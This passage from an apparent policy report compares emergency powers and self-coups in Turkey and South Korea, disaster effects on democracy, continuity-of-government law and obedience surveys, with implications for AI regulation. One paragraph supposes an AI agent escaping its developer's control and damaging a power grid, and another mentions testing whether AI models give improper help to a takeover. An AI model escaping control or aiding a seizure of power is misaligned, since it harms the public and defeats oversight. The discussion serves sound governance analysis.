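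The council that supervises judges suspended 2,745 of them the day after the coup attempt, before anyone had declared an emergency, which suggests that lists already existed. The police also arrested two members of the Constitutional Court. The court had reviewed emergency decrees in the early 1990s, but in October it abandoned those precedents and ruled that it had no power to do so. The government later created a commission to hear appeals. The commission issued its first decisions in December 2017, and by early 2023 it had upheld about 18,000 of the roughly 127,000 applications it had received, or one in seven.

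The government used the same two years to replace the parliamentary system with a presidential one. In January 2017 parliament passed 18 constitutional amendments with 339 votes, nine more than it needed to call a referendum. The amendments abolished the office of prime minister and let the president appoint ministers and issue decrees outside an emergency. Voters approved them in April with 51.4 per cent of the vote, when the government could ban rallies and had jailed the leaders of the main Kurdish party. Erdoğan took office under the new rules on 9 July 2018, and the emergency lapsed ten days later, when he could already issue decrees without it.

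Bruce Ackerman's escalator might have changed this. The government and its nationalist allies had 346 of 550 votes, or 63 per cent, almost the same share as the imaginary governing party in the earlier example. Those votes would have met the 60 per cent threshold (330) in autumn 2016 but not the 70 per cent threshold (385) about two months later. The emergency would have ended around December, before the vote on the amendments and the referendum. That would still have been too late for the people dismissed on 1 September. And a government that had already suspended thousands of judges might have found a way round the rule.

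Turkey's decline began before the emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Erdoğan's party put loyalists into the police, the prosecution service and the civil service during its first term, and later took on the army, the media and the courts. The coup attempt gave the government a real danger to cite, and many people who might have refused to carry out the decrees had already left or were on the lists themselves.

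### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled the National Assembly, declared it on the evening of 3 December 2024. Under the constitution, the president should comply if a majority of the Assembly votes to end martial law, according to OPB's *South Korea's lawmakers vote to lift president's martial law declaration* (2024). Unlike Hindenburg, Yoon had no power to dissolve the legislature, so to prevent such a vote he had to stop it from meeting.

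The timeline below draws on Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, Rising and Kim's *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Newsday, 2024) and Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*. The three accounts differ slightly on some of the times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:23 pm | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 10:40 pm | The main opposition party calls legislators to an emergency session |
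| 11:00 pm | Martial law takes effect |
| 11:28 pm | The army announces a ban on political activity and controls on the media |
| About midnight | More than 150 legislators have arrived at the Assembly |
| 12:35 to 1:01 am | The speaker reaches the chamber and opens the session |
| 1:02 or 1:03 am | Legislators vote 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| 4:20 to 4:29 am | Yoon announces that he will comply |
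| About 4:30 am | Martial law ends after an emergency cabinet meeting |

Many legislators had to climb in to reach the chamber. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast his car journey live for nearly 23 minutes, asked the public to come and help, and then filmed himself climbing over a fence. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, aged 67, also climbed one. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, called for the decree to end too, which gave soldiers and police an early sign that opposition to it crossed party lines.

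Special forces landed on the grounds by helicopter and broke windows to get into the main building. Staff blocked the doors with tables and chairs and sprayed fire extinguishers at the troops, according to To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law*. Legislators shouted at Woo to hurry, but he urged patience because a procedural flaw would have given Yoon a reason to ignore the vote.

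The margin was fairly narrow. The motion needed a majority of the Assembly's 300 members, or 151 votes. If soldiers had removed 40 of the 190 legislators before the vote, it would have failed.

*SPECIAL NOTE* (2025) gives an English version of the Constitutional Court's verdict on Yoon's impeachment, which acting Chief Justice Moon read out in April 2025. The court found that Yoon had told the special forces commander that there seemed to be no quorum, and that his men should "break down the doors" and drag everyone out. Yoon also called the national police chief six times. The defence minister had a military intelligence unit track 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders.

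The generals passed many of these orders on, but they and their subordinates carried them out slowly or only in part. In September 2026 a Seoul court convicted five commanders, as Choi (최, 2026) describes in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*. The judges found that Lee Jin-woo, who led the capital's garrison, had ordered subordinates to pull legislators out, but had also sent his troops in unarmed. The army chief of staff, Park An-su, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. The judges found that Lee's troops used no direct violence partly because field officers and soldiers did their duties passively, and partly because citizens resisted. The Constitutional Court had reached the same view of the night as a whole.

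The police were more obedient. They checked the text of the army's proclamation, then closed the Assembly to everyone, including legislators. The proclamation was unconstitutional, as the Constitutional Court later held, but that night it looked like an official order from the lawful martial law commander. An AI system controlling the gates would have needed to judge within minutes whether this apparently official order was legal.

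Soldiers began leaving the building minutes after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon said he would comply and while martial law was still formally in force. Their departure is some of the best evidence from the five cases that a public, legally defined signal can change what people expect of each other. But most of what courts know about the soldiers' reluctance comes from people who faced prison or disgrace, and slowness caused by confusion is easy to describe afterwards as refusal.

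Poor preparation does not fully explain Yoon's failure. At the commanders' trial, the court heard about notes in which Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, had listed the 14 arrests, detention sites and the seizure of election servers. Much of what the troops did that night matched the notes. In a separate case, according to Yonhap's *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), judges found that Yoon had approved sending drones into North Korea to provoke it and create conditions for martial law. But few people were involved in the planning. The judges in the commanders' trial found too little evidence that even Park had taken part, and Yoon told his cabinet just before he went on television. Secrecy kept the plan from leaking, but it also meant that the people who had to carry it out learned of it at the same time as the public.

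### The removal and the trials

The Assembly's second attempt to impeach Yoon succeeded on 14 December 2024 and suspended his authority. His bodyguards still obeyed him for longer than the army had. In January 2025 they blocked investigators who came to detain him with a court warrant, and it took a second operation to arrest him.

South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon on 4 April 2025. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court upholds impeachment of President Yoon* notes that the vote was 8 to 0. The court ruled that it could review a declaration of martial law even though the decision was highly political, whereas Turkey's court had declined to review emergency decrees. It accepted that the opposition had pursued an unusual number of impeachments (22 motions since Yoon took office), but held that political deadlock was not a military emergency and that he had ordinary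 legal remedies. It also found that Yoon had failed to hold proper cabinet deliberations, obtain ministers' signatures or notify the Assembly.

Criminal courts have been slower. The table shows where the cases stood on 4 December 2026, two years after the decree. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) is the main source for Yoon's own cases, and *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나* (Hong [홍], 2026) is the main source for those of his co-defendants.

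| Defendant | Charge or role | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | Leading an insurrection | Life in prison; appeal verdict due 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | Obstructing his arrest and related offences | Seven years, final |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | Drones sent to North Korea | 23 years on appeal, down from 30 |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Insurrection | 30 years at first trial |
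| Han Duck-soo, prime minister | Insurrection | 15 years on appeal; Supreme Court ordered a retrial |
| Cho Ji-ho, police chief | Insurrection | 12 years at first trial |
| Five military commanders | Insurrection | Nine to 18 years at first trial |

The seven-year sentence also covers Yoon's handling of the official proclamation. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he infringed cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsified the proclamation afterwards to hide the lapse, and then destroyed it. He evidently wanted a properly signed document even though he was sending soldiers into parliament.

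The Supreme Court's ruling on Han, on 19 November 2026, was its first finding that the martial law amounted to insurrection. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026), the court held that Han took part in the insurrection after the declaration, when he pressed ministers to sign the decree and discussed cutting power and water to media outlets. It did not find him guilty for suggesting a cabinet meeting beforehand or for helping to summon ministers so that the meeting would look like a formal deliberation. The ruling makes clear that officials must stop once an unlawful decree is out. It does less to deter people who help make a decree look lawful in advance, even though better preparation might have made Yoon's decree harder to resist.

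In the decision rule for officers and officials, the trials raise *P*, the loss from joining a takeover that fails, but they may raise it less than the sentences suggest. South Korea convicted the former military ruler Chun Doo-hwan of insurrection in the 1990s and pardoned him within a year of his final sentence. Cooperation also reduced punishment in the recent trials. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, played the leading part in the operation at the Assembly but received the shortest sentence of the five after he confessed early and testified consistently.

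The dispute has continued after the verdicts. Yonhap's *DPK moves to impeach chief justice over martial law ruling* (2026) reports that the governing Democratic Party announced on the day of the Han ruling that it would seek to impeach the chief justice. In a Gallup Korea poll from late November 2026, cited in Pan's (潘) *韩国戒严风波两年后* (2026), 57 per cent called the martial law an insurrection, down from 71 per cent just after it happened.

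### Speed, obedience and legal form

The five cases compare as follows.

| Case | Legal instrument | Obedience needed | What the checks did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930–33 | Emergency decrees, then the Enabling Act | Deputies, police, civil servants | President dissolved the Reichstag when it objected | 32 months |
| Peru, 1992 | None valid | Army command | Congress had no force behind it | One night |
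| Peru, 2022 | None valid | Army, police, ministers | Congress removed him and police arrested him | About two hours |
| Turkey, 2016–18 | State of emergency, then a referendum | Officials, judges | Parliament renewed it and the top court declined to review decrees | Two years |
| South Korea, 2024 | Martial law decree | Commanders, soldiers, police | Assembly voted to end it | Six hours |

Sudden takeovers were over in hours, so only people who could act within hours affected the result. Courts were too slow. The German court took 97 days to rule on Prussia, and South Korea's took 122 days to remove Yoon. Late rulings can still influence the next group of officers, as Peru's earlier convictions may have done in 2022. But a safeguard against a sudden seizure has to rest with a body that can meet the same day and that the executive doesn't control. The Reichstag had nearly the same power to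 cancel emergency measures as South Korea's Assembly, but lost it because the president could dissolve the Reichstag.

South Korea's legislators seem to have drawn this lesson. In July 2025 they amended the martial law statute to bar soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the speaker's permission. A president willing to break the constitution could break that rule too, but an officer would now find it harder to claim that he thought an order to enter was lawful.

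The takeovers in Turkey and Germany succeeded without full obedience, and the one in Seoul failed even though no unit mutinied. Soldiers in Seoul moved slowly and a general withheld weapons, which gave 190 legislators time to vote to end the emergency. Similar delays achieved little in Turkey and Germany because no vote or ruling was coming that would end the emergency there. Passive resistance probably helps most when another institution can use the extra time.

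The appearance of legality helped leaders in Germany and Turkey, where most officials carried out orders that looked valid. But Fujimori succeeded with no legal basis, so an obvious breach of the law does not guarantee resistance. An army that has already decided to support the president can ignore the breach. When the army is undecided, as in Lima in 2022 and in Seoul, a clear rule can help officers choose the same side.

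### How far five cases can be trusted

*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), a comparison from the Israel Democracy Institute, offers a partial check because it selects countries by a stated rule. Each country had to have been a democracy for at least 15 consecutive years before its decline began. Germany in 1930 and Peru in 1992 would both fail this test, so two of the three collapses described here happened in young democracies.

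The governments of Hungary and Venezuela also used legal means to expand their powers, without needing to send soldiers into parliament. Hungary's government created a migration emergency through ordinary legislation and repeatedly rewrote the constitution's emergency provisions. In Venezuela, an enabling law in 2000 gave Hugo Chávez legislative powers, which he used to issue 49 decrees.

South Korea fits the institute's framework less well. Dagan and Benvenisty use "autocratization" only for gradual decline, and judge the chance of a coup or self-coup in a stable, healthy democracy close to zero. Yoon's decree came after more than 35 years of democracy. They could answer that South Korea was no longer healthy, since the institute dates the erosion of its democracy to 2013 and finds it under both left-wing and right-wing governments. But anyone drafting safeguards would then need to know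 in advance which democracies are healthy. The institute thinks it is too early to judge the failed decree's full effects.

Like the institute's countries, the five cases here are a biased selection, because they are famous for their dramatic outcomes. They leave out abandoned attempts and the many governments that declared an emergency and ended it on time. Luck may also have mattered more than it seems to in hindsight. If soldiers had reached the chamber in Seoul half an hour earlier, South Korea's constitutional order might have fallen, and its fall might now seem inevitable.

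Five cases can easily mislead, because an unrelated feature may match the outcomes by chance. Two of the five legal orders held. Suppose an unrelated feature, such as a president born in a small town, is also present in exactly two of the five. There are ten ways to choose two cases from five, so the chance that the feature matches the two survivors perfectly is one in ten. Someone who examined ten such features, each independent of the others, would have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one perfect but meaningless match. A legislature that voted in time is also a perfect match, but it is a more believable explanation than a president's birthplace because the coordination model predicts it, and because in Seoul the soldiers started to leave straight after the vote.

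## Evidence from disasters, war and societal collapse

In the five cases of the previous section, the state kept working, and the dispute was over whom its police, judges and officials would obey. A war, a pandemic or a long blackout can also leave a government without people to do those jobs. Ben Anderson's *Scenes of emergency*, a study of Britain's emergency law between 1920 and 1973, found that the people who wrote and revised the law worried both that the state would do too much and that events would overwhelm it.

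### Too much state or too little

A law could require AI developers to let inspectors examine their models before release, and allow courts to fine developers that refuse. The two dangers would damage such a law in different ways.

| | The state does too much | The state can do very little |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Work, but on the executive's terms | Go unpaid and cannot travel or communicate |
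| Courts | Sit, but may decline to review the executive | May not sit, and nobody carries out their orders |
| Who escapes the law | The government and its allies | Anyone who chooses to |
| What would help | Limits on the executive | Backups, successors and room to improvise |

The remedies in the last row conflict, because a rule that lets one surviving official act without the usual approvals is useful after a breakdown but dangerous before one.

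A breakdown bad enough to stop inspections would probably also stop most training of frontier models, which needs a lot of electricity and working chips. The law would then matter mainly for models that already exist. This is a guess based on what the technology needs, because there is no historical case to check it against.

### Storms on islands

Storms, like earthquakes, are a useful test of whether crises make governments less democratic, because no government can cause them. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, studied island countries between 1950 and 2020. They chose islands because a storm can cross the whole of a small one, whereas Hurricane Katrina wrecked New Orleans without much effect on the United States as a whole. By their count, 35 of the world's 47 island countries had at least one recorded storm, and the other 12, including Iceland and Singapore,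 had none. They left out the very smallest islands, as well as Australia and Indonesia, which they considered too large.

A study of island countries compared each country's Polity score, which runs from −10 to 10, after a storm year with its own average and long-run trend, and with the scores of islands that had no storms that year. Scores were 0.69 points lower on average in the year after a storm (about 3.4 per cent of the scale), though the data are consistent with a drop of anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1 points. Because Polity scores are whole numbers, many islands probably lost nothing and a few lost several points.

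The effect lasted six or seven years. Rahman and colleagues added up the yearly effects and reported a cumulative fall of 5.4 points, about a quarter of the scale. After one average storm year, a country would score roughly 0.8 points lower in each of the next seven years (5.4 divided by 7). It would end up five points lower only if every year were an average storm year. An earlier version, which Deakin University described, used data up to 2009 and found a similar fall in the first year (3.46 per cent) but only 10.1 per cent over five years.

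Rahman and colleagues explain the result as a kind of bargain. Survivors who get no help may revolt, so the government provides relief while tightening its control, and most people tolerate the control in return. Trujillo's response to the Dominican hurricane of 1930 fits this explanation well. He organized relief promptly, Congress suspended constitutional guarantees so that he could carry it out, and by the time martial law ended in 1934 he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. Storms did not make coups more likely, which also suggests that the change comes from leaders already in office.

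Foreign aid may help to pay for the bargain. Political rights on the islands were worse in years with more disaster aid and better in years with more ordinary development aid. In Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations*, Rahman argues that this is because donors often tie development aid to democratic commitments but attach no such conditions to disaster aid. However, worse storms attract more disaster aid, so part of the link between disaster aid and worse political rights may be due to the storms themselves.

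The study has other weaknesses. A storm can enter the main disaster database if the government declares an emergency over it, so a leader looking for a pretext can help put a modest storm on the list. Rahman and colleagues therefore built a second measure from wind speed, air pressure and the storm's path over land. It gave a similar fall in democracy (4.25 per cent), but the link between storms and weaker political rights, which is central to their explanation, disappeared. The result also depends on the statistical adjustments. Without them, the islands' average score was about 4.7 both after storms and in other years.

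Rahman and colleagues found no effect of storms in coastal or landlocked countries, and most frontier AI developers work in large countries of that kind. A cyberattack or an engineered pandemic might reach every part of a large country, as a cyclone can reach every part of Fiji, but this is an analogy that can't be tested with the storm data.

### Disasters in the rest of the world

By contrast, a broader study of 170 countries between 1960 and 2019, *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024), found that most aspects of democracy improved slightly in years with a disaster. The gains were clearer for freedom of expression and civil society than for the conduct of elections, and they were short-lived. The study gives the example of the 1985 earthquake in Mexico, then under authoritarian rule. The government's incompetence drew unprecedented criticism,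 and the ruling party had to recognise opposition groups, which became important to the recovery.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Rydén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Islands, 1950–2020 | 170 countries, 1960–2019 |
| Disasters | Storms | All natural disasters in the database |
| Measure of democracy | Polity | V-Dem |
| Change, as a share of the scale | 3.4% lower the next year | 1.3% higher, mostly in the same year |
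| Allows for each country's own trend | Yes | No |

The last row may explain part of the disagreement. A country that was becoming freer for other reasons would also have had a freer press, which reports more disasters. Under Rydén and colleagues' method, the increase in freedom could then wrongly appear to be an effect of the disasters.

They also separated emergencies by cause, which Lührmann and Rooney had not done. Emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with losses of democracy, those over terrorism with no change, and those over natural disasters with gains. The size of those gains is suspicious. At 0.22 on V-Dem's scale, it is more than twice the fall that counts as autocratization. But the ordering makes sense, because governments have opponents to target in a war or a wave of protest, but usually not in a flood. An AI emergency could be of either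 sort. A failed power grid resembles a flood, while a protest movement against data centres, or a hostile state stealing a model, gives the government somebody to suppress.

Researchers at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation also used V-Dem data but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, they report that natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, which they attribute mainly to emergency measures that are hard to reverse. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, likewise found more harm to basic rights where emergencies were easier to declare.

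These findings can all be true at once. Suppose 4 per cent of countries start to decline in an ordinary year and 6 per cent in a disaster year, and each decline lowers a country's score on V-Dem's scale by 0.1. The extra declines would lower the average by only 0.002, and a gain of 0.013 across all countries would hide that. Disasters may do a little good in most countries and serious harm in a few, and anyone designing a safeguard has to care more about those few.

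### Leaders who panic and crowds that do not

*The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports the claim by Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse there, that politicians tend to seek more power in times of crisis. His example was COVID-19, when governments brought in tighter laws and more surveillance. A few months later, CSER expressed the worry that such rules would quickly become the norm. Trujillo fits the pattern, and so does the Patriot Act, which widened the US government's surveillance powers within weeks of the attacks of September 2001.

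Sociologists who study disasters have found that mass panic is rare, looting is usually limited, and survivors do much of the early rescue work themselves. Investigators found little panic among the people who escaped from the World Trade Center. This research fits rather well with Kemp's claim, despite seeming to contradict it, because it is about ordinary people and Kemp's claim is about rulers. Some sociologists speak of "elite panic", in which officials expect disorder and act on the expectation. After the Alaska earthquake of 1964, the police in Anchorage suspended search and rescue and hurriedly deputised men to guard against a crime wave, while most residents were helping. In New Orleans in 2005, the mayor took police off rescue work to deal with looters.

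If this is right, one of the usual arguments for sweeping powers, that they prevent public disorder, is weak. But most of the disasters that sociologists have studied were local and short, with help coming from outside. Nobody knows how long people would keep cooperating if a whole continent ran short of food.

Kemp's claim holds better for taking emergency powers than for keeping them. Britain's government took almost unlimited control of people and property in 1940, but Parliament kept sitting, postponed the general election by only a year at a time, and let it go ahead in July 1945, when voters removed Winston Churchill. The United States ended its national emergency over COVID-19 in April 2023. A reflex to take power seems common, but whether governments keep that power depends on who has to approve its renewal, as it did in Turkey and Germany.

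### Ancient societies after climate disasters

No modern democracy has gone through a societal collapse, so research on collapse relies on much older societies. In *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies*, Peregrine (2018) tested two rival ideas on 33 of them: that societies cope better with disasters when more people take part in decisions, and that they cope better when their social norms are strict.

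Strictness and exclusion are hard to measure from ruins. Jehn (2023) explains in *Participation, inclusion, democracy, and resilience* that Peregrine judged strictness from signs such as standardised houses and pottery and prominent communal rituals. He scored exclusion on things like leaders' privileges, how far leaders set themselves apart and whether they shared authority. He then compared both scores with changes in population, health, nutrition and conflict after a climate disaster. Less exclusive societies came through better, while strictness made no difference.

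Peregrine repeated the study in 2021 for a cold period in the sixth century, when several volcanic eruptions lowered temperatures by one or two degrees and ruined harvests. He considers it the closest historical parallel to the nuclear winter that might follow a small nuclear war. Among 20 societies, chosen partly because they had not influenced each other, the less hierarchical ones again had smaller losses.

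Archaeologists sometimes call such comparisons natural experiments, as *The human experience of social transformation* does. They are much weaker natural experiments than the storms, because hierarchy was not assigned to these societies at random, and a hierarchical state may also have had larger cities and more to lose. Peregrine's exclusion score also includes a society's contacts with foreigners, which could affect survival through trade or disease. *Navigating polycrisis* points out that a supposed collapse may be a way of adapting, so a scale that counts change as damage could record a society that survived by reorganising itself as a failure.

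Blanton and colleagues, whose work Jehn also summarises, scored 30 premodern states on how fairly they taxed and judged people and whether their rulers' power had limits. Better-governed states made their people better off but lasted no longer than the others, and their collapses tended to be slightly more severe. The suggested reason is that people had come to depend on what the state provided. If the same is true of AI governance, a country that relies on a capable AI regulator might cope worse after losing it than a country that never had one.

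That last step is an analogy, as is almost any inference from these societies to AI policy. None of them had a regulator, and a "less exclusive" society could still be far from democratic. The nearest evidence for modern states is Lin's study of 150 countries between 1995 and 2009, which Jehn's review also covers. It found that disasters killed or harmed fewer people where the state was both democratic and capable. However, Lin used a crude measure of capability, government spending as a share of the economy, and the disasters were far smaller than a collapse.

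### Which countries might hold together

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents, 75 from a systematic search and 77 added by specialists, to assess which places could best withstand a global catastrophe. TheScenarios included nuclear war, huge volcanic eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks and the loss of electricity across a continent. Good governance, meaning more democracy and less inequality, came up repeatedly as an advantage, as did isolation, self-sufficiency in food and decentralisation. No place is safe from every catastrophe. Australia had the most advantages, but even Australia depends on trade.

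The review collects researchers' suggestions more than it tests them, and a single mention in one document was enough to put a factor on its list. Its historical evidence for political participation relies heavily on the same sixth-century cold period that Peregrine studied. Kemp, who told Stanford University (2026) that democracy is what makes societies more durable, is also one of its co-authors. Peregrine, Kemp and the review are therefore not three independent sources. Some separate evidence comes from COVID-19, when more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer deaths.

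Several of the factors conflict. Advanced industry helps a country prevent a collapse, but surviving one is easier with simple technology. For example, Ukraine could run its electricity grid by hand after Russian cyberattacks because the grid was old. Decentralised systems have no single point of failure, but a national response needs central direction.

The loss of communications is the most worrying failure for the legal order. Jehn and colleagues note that restarting a dead grid requires long-distance communication, and that some armed forces probably have backup systems but civilians are less likely to. After a long blackout, a general might be able to reach every province when the speaker of parliament could not contact anyone. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, legislators could summon each other and the public within minutes. Without that ability, a breakdown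 could lead to a seizure of power that nobody had planned beforehand.

Jehn and colleagues define resilience as maintaining critical functions and human welfare, a definition that doesn't mention courts. They count Cuba, a one-party state, as resilient in some respects because it has coped with shortages of fuel and fertiliser. A country could therefore be resilient by their definition and still lose its constitution. They also find that Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland are among the countries most often mentioned as resilient, but most frontier AI developers work elsewhere.

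### Whether democracy would return

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill have both argued that if a catastrophe destroyed most of the world's governments, the prospects for democracy would be worse than they are today. A war might destroy the existing democracies in particular, and survivors of years of hunger might trust strangers less. MacAskill also thinks that today's level of democracy owes a lot to luck, so a second run of history would probably produce less of it.

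There are reasonable replies to the worry that democracy would not return after a collapse. Some remote democracies would probably survive a nuclear war, and if Australia and New Zealand kept their constitutions, democracy would not have to be reinvented. Forms of popular government also seem to have arisen independently several times, in ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois confederacy and Tlaxcala in Mexico. Industrialisation may also favour democracy, whatever came before it.

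Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a return of democracy. Suppose each of thirty isolated societies had a one in twenty chance of developing some form of democracy by itself. The chance that at least one would do so is 79 per cent (1 − 0.95^30), which supports the optimists. But on average only 5 per cent of them would, compared with nearly half of the world's countries today, which supports MacAskill. The one in twenty figure is invented, but nobody can supply a much better one because historians disagree about which early societies were democratic and whether they influenced each other.

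More recent history suggests that democracy can return after a collapse, but doesn't settle whether it would. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies soon after 1945, when much of both countries lay in ruins, but under occupation by foreign democracies, which might not survive a global collapse. Somaliland, which broke away when the Somali state fell apart in 1991, did much better than the rest of the country. It built its own institutions with little outside help, and elected presidents there have since lost office to opponents. The political scientist Daniel Treisman has found that most past transitions to democracy resulted from rulers' mistakes, which means that democracy can return without anyone planning it, but that nobody can count on this happening.

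Even if democracy returned quickly, a new parliament would have to pass the country's AI laws again, and it would have more urgent things to do.

### Continuity-of-government law

Continuity-of-government laws are meant to prevent gaps in authority. In the United States, many of them date from the Cold War, when officials had to plan for a nuclear attack that might kill most of a state's government in a day. The federal government wrote a template, and 35 state constitutions now contain some version of it, according to *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024). Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, asks what these provisions would allow if AI caused the emergency, for instance by disabling critical infrastructure.

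Frazier concentrates on legislatures because other scholars have mostly written about governors. During COVID-19, governors in many states lost some of the legal and public support for acting alone, and many legislatures gained authority. Since state legislatures have rarely invoked the continuity provisions, courts have not ruled on what triggers them or how far they reach. Frazier wants lawyers to settle these questions before a crisis, and would prefer that states amend the provisions.

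In the common wording, the trigger is an emergency resulting from "disasters caused by enemy attack". A foreign state's cyberattack might qualify, but it is much less clear that a criminal gang's would. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and accidentally damaged a power grid, there may be no enemy behind it. Some US states have widened the wording. Washington's voters added "catastrophic incidents" in 2019, which would probably cover an accident but does not specify how severe it must be.

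Once the provision applies, the legislature can usually arrange temporary successors for officials who are dead or out of reach, and take other measures that are "necessary and proper" to keep the government running. Many versions also let it depart from the rest of the constitution where compliance would be impracticable or cause too much delay. The succession power is fairly safe, and it would give an AI regulator an acting head. The power to take other measures could cover moving the capital for a month, seizing a data centre or postponing an election. The common wording does not specify which of these it allows, or how long "temporary" lasts.

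It also leaves unclear who counts as the legislature. Suppose a chamber has 100 members and a quorum of 51, and after an attack only 40 can be found. The 40 could declare the quorum impracticable and carry on, but without a quorum they are not yet a legislature, so they may not have the power to declare anything. A strict reading leaves the state with no lawmakers when it most needs them, while a generous one lets any 40 members who control the building announce that the other 60 are unreachable.

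## Surveys and experiments on whether people, or AI models, would go along

If 40 legislators declared their 60 colleagues unreachable and carried on without them, the result would depend on whether clerks, police officers and voters went along. Researchers can't stage such a crisis, but they can describe one to people and ask what they would do. They can also ask an AI model for improper help, such as writing a plan, and observe whether it actually provides that help, while a survey answer only predicts what a person might do.

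### Voters who dislike undemocratic candidates but vote for them

In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Graham and Svolik measured how many votes an American politician loses by taking an undemocratic position. They presented about 1,700 people with pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each candidate's race, gender, party and policies varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also supported something undemocratic, such as gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party) or ignoring court rulings.

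On average, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 per cent of their vote share. *Americans prize party loyalty* (2020), a summary of the research, cautions that pairing candidates at random may have exaggerated the loss. Random pairing often gives voters a rival whose policies suit them, so they can punish the undemocratic candidate while giving up little on policy. When Graham and Svolik looked only at pairings that resembled real elections, the loss fell to 3.5 per cent. Only about 13 per cent of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over such a position if that meant voting for the other party.

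Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's special election for the US House in May 2017. The night before election day, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist who had asked him about health policy. About 70 per cent of Montanans vote by absentee ballot, according to the Polarization Research Lab, so most had voted before the assault, and the researchers could compare early votes with later ones. Gianforte won by about six percentage points. He would have lost if roughly another tenth of those who voted on the day had switched to his opponent.

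Some voters may support undemocratic politicians without thinking they are giving up democracy. The political scientist Suthan Krishnarajan ran experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies, and found that people tend to judge undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it serves policies they like. This would make a campaign to "defend democracy" less effective, because the offending politician's supporters would think it was aimed at somebody else.

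Gerrymandering is much milder than closing a parliament, so these figures don't show how many votes a leader would lose by staging a self-coup. The approval Fujimori won in 1992 suggests that a leader can stage one without losing any.

### Trading rights for safety in the pandemic

In March 2020, while people in Spain were living through the COVID-19 outbreak, Francesc Amat and colleagues ran survey experiments there and compared respondents' answers with what the same people had said before the outbreak. Respondents had become more supportive of strong leadership and government by experts, and more willing to give up individual freedom.

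Marcella Alsan and colleagues collected about 550,000 responses in 15 countries. They used experiments and natural differences in exposure to Covid-19 to estimate how fear for one's health affects willingness to give up rights. A one-standard-deviation increase in worry, roughly the difference between an average respondent and a distinctly anxious one, raised that willingness by 68 to 83 per cent of the gap between the average American and the average Chinese respondent. Poorer and less educated people were less willing to give up rights in every country, and so were people who had lived under undemocratic governments.

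These answers correlated with behavior such as demand for contact-tracing apps, donations and signing petitions. But agreeing to a lockdown during an epidemic can be reasonable. The results give more reason to worry about the design of emergency constitutions than about the public, because they imply that support for extra powers is highest when a government asks for them. Schmidt and Kimbrell feared this "mirage of consensus".

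### Soldiers who know they should refuse

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts polled 818 active-duty US service members in 2025 about when they would disobey an order. According to UMass Amherst (2025), 80 per cent understood their duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders. Nine per cent said they would obey any order.

Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) reports that just over 40 per cent of respondents named specific orders they would feel compelled to disobey. The most common answer was "harming civilians", given by 26 per cent. Another 15 per cent gave other examples, such as torturing prisoners or harming US troops.

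None of these examples resembles the orders that decided the cases described earlier. Police in Seoul had to close a gate, and Turkish officials had to remove listed people from the payroll. Either order could do harm without anyone shooting a civilian. A soldier could therefore sincerely intend to refuse every order on the American list and still help to close a legislature.

People may also recognise a duty without acting on it. In a separate 2025 UMass Amherst poll, Americans with military training imagined being ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city. Forty-four per cent said they would comply and 42 per cent said they would refuse. The other 14 per cent gave a different answer, often expressing reluctance. The two polls had different respondents, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, fewer than half said they would refuse an order that would harm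 civilians about as plainly as any order could. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, the lab's director, Charli Carpenter, calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey.

The polls reveal little about civil servants, for whom an unlawful decree would look much more like ordinary work.

### Why intentions are a poor guide

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, a man in a lab coat told volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks of increasing strength. The shocks were fake. Twenty-six of the 40 volunteers went up to the highest setting. When Milgram described the procedure to other people and asked what they would do, all of them predicted they would stop before the highest setting. Critics have since argued that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake. That makes the result less alarming, but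 it doesn't fully explain the gap between what people predicted and what the volunteers did.

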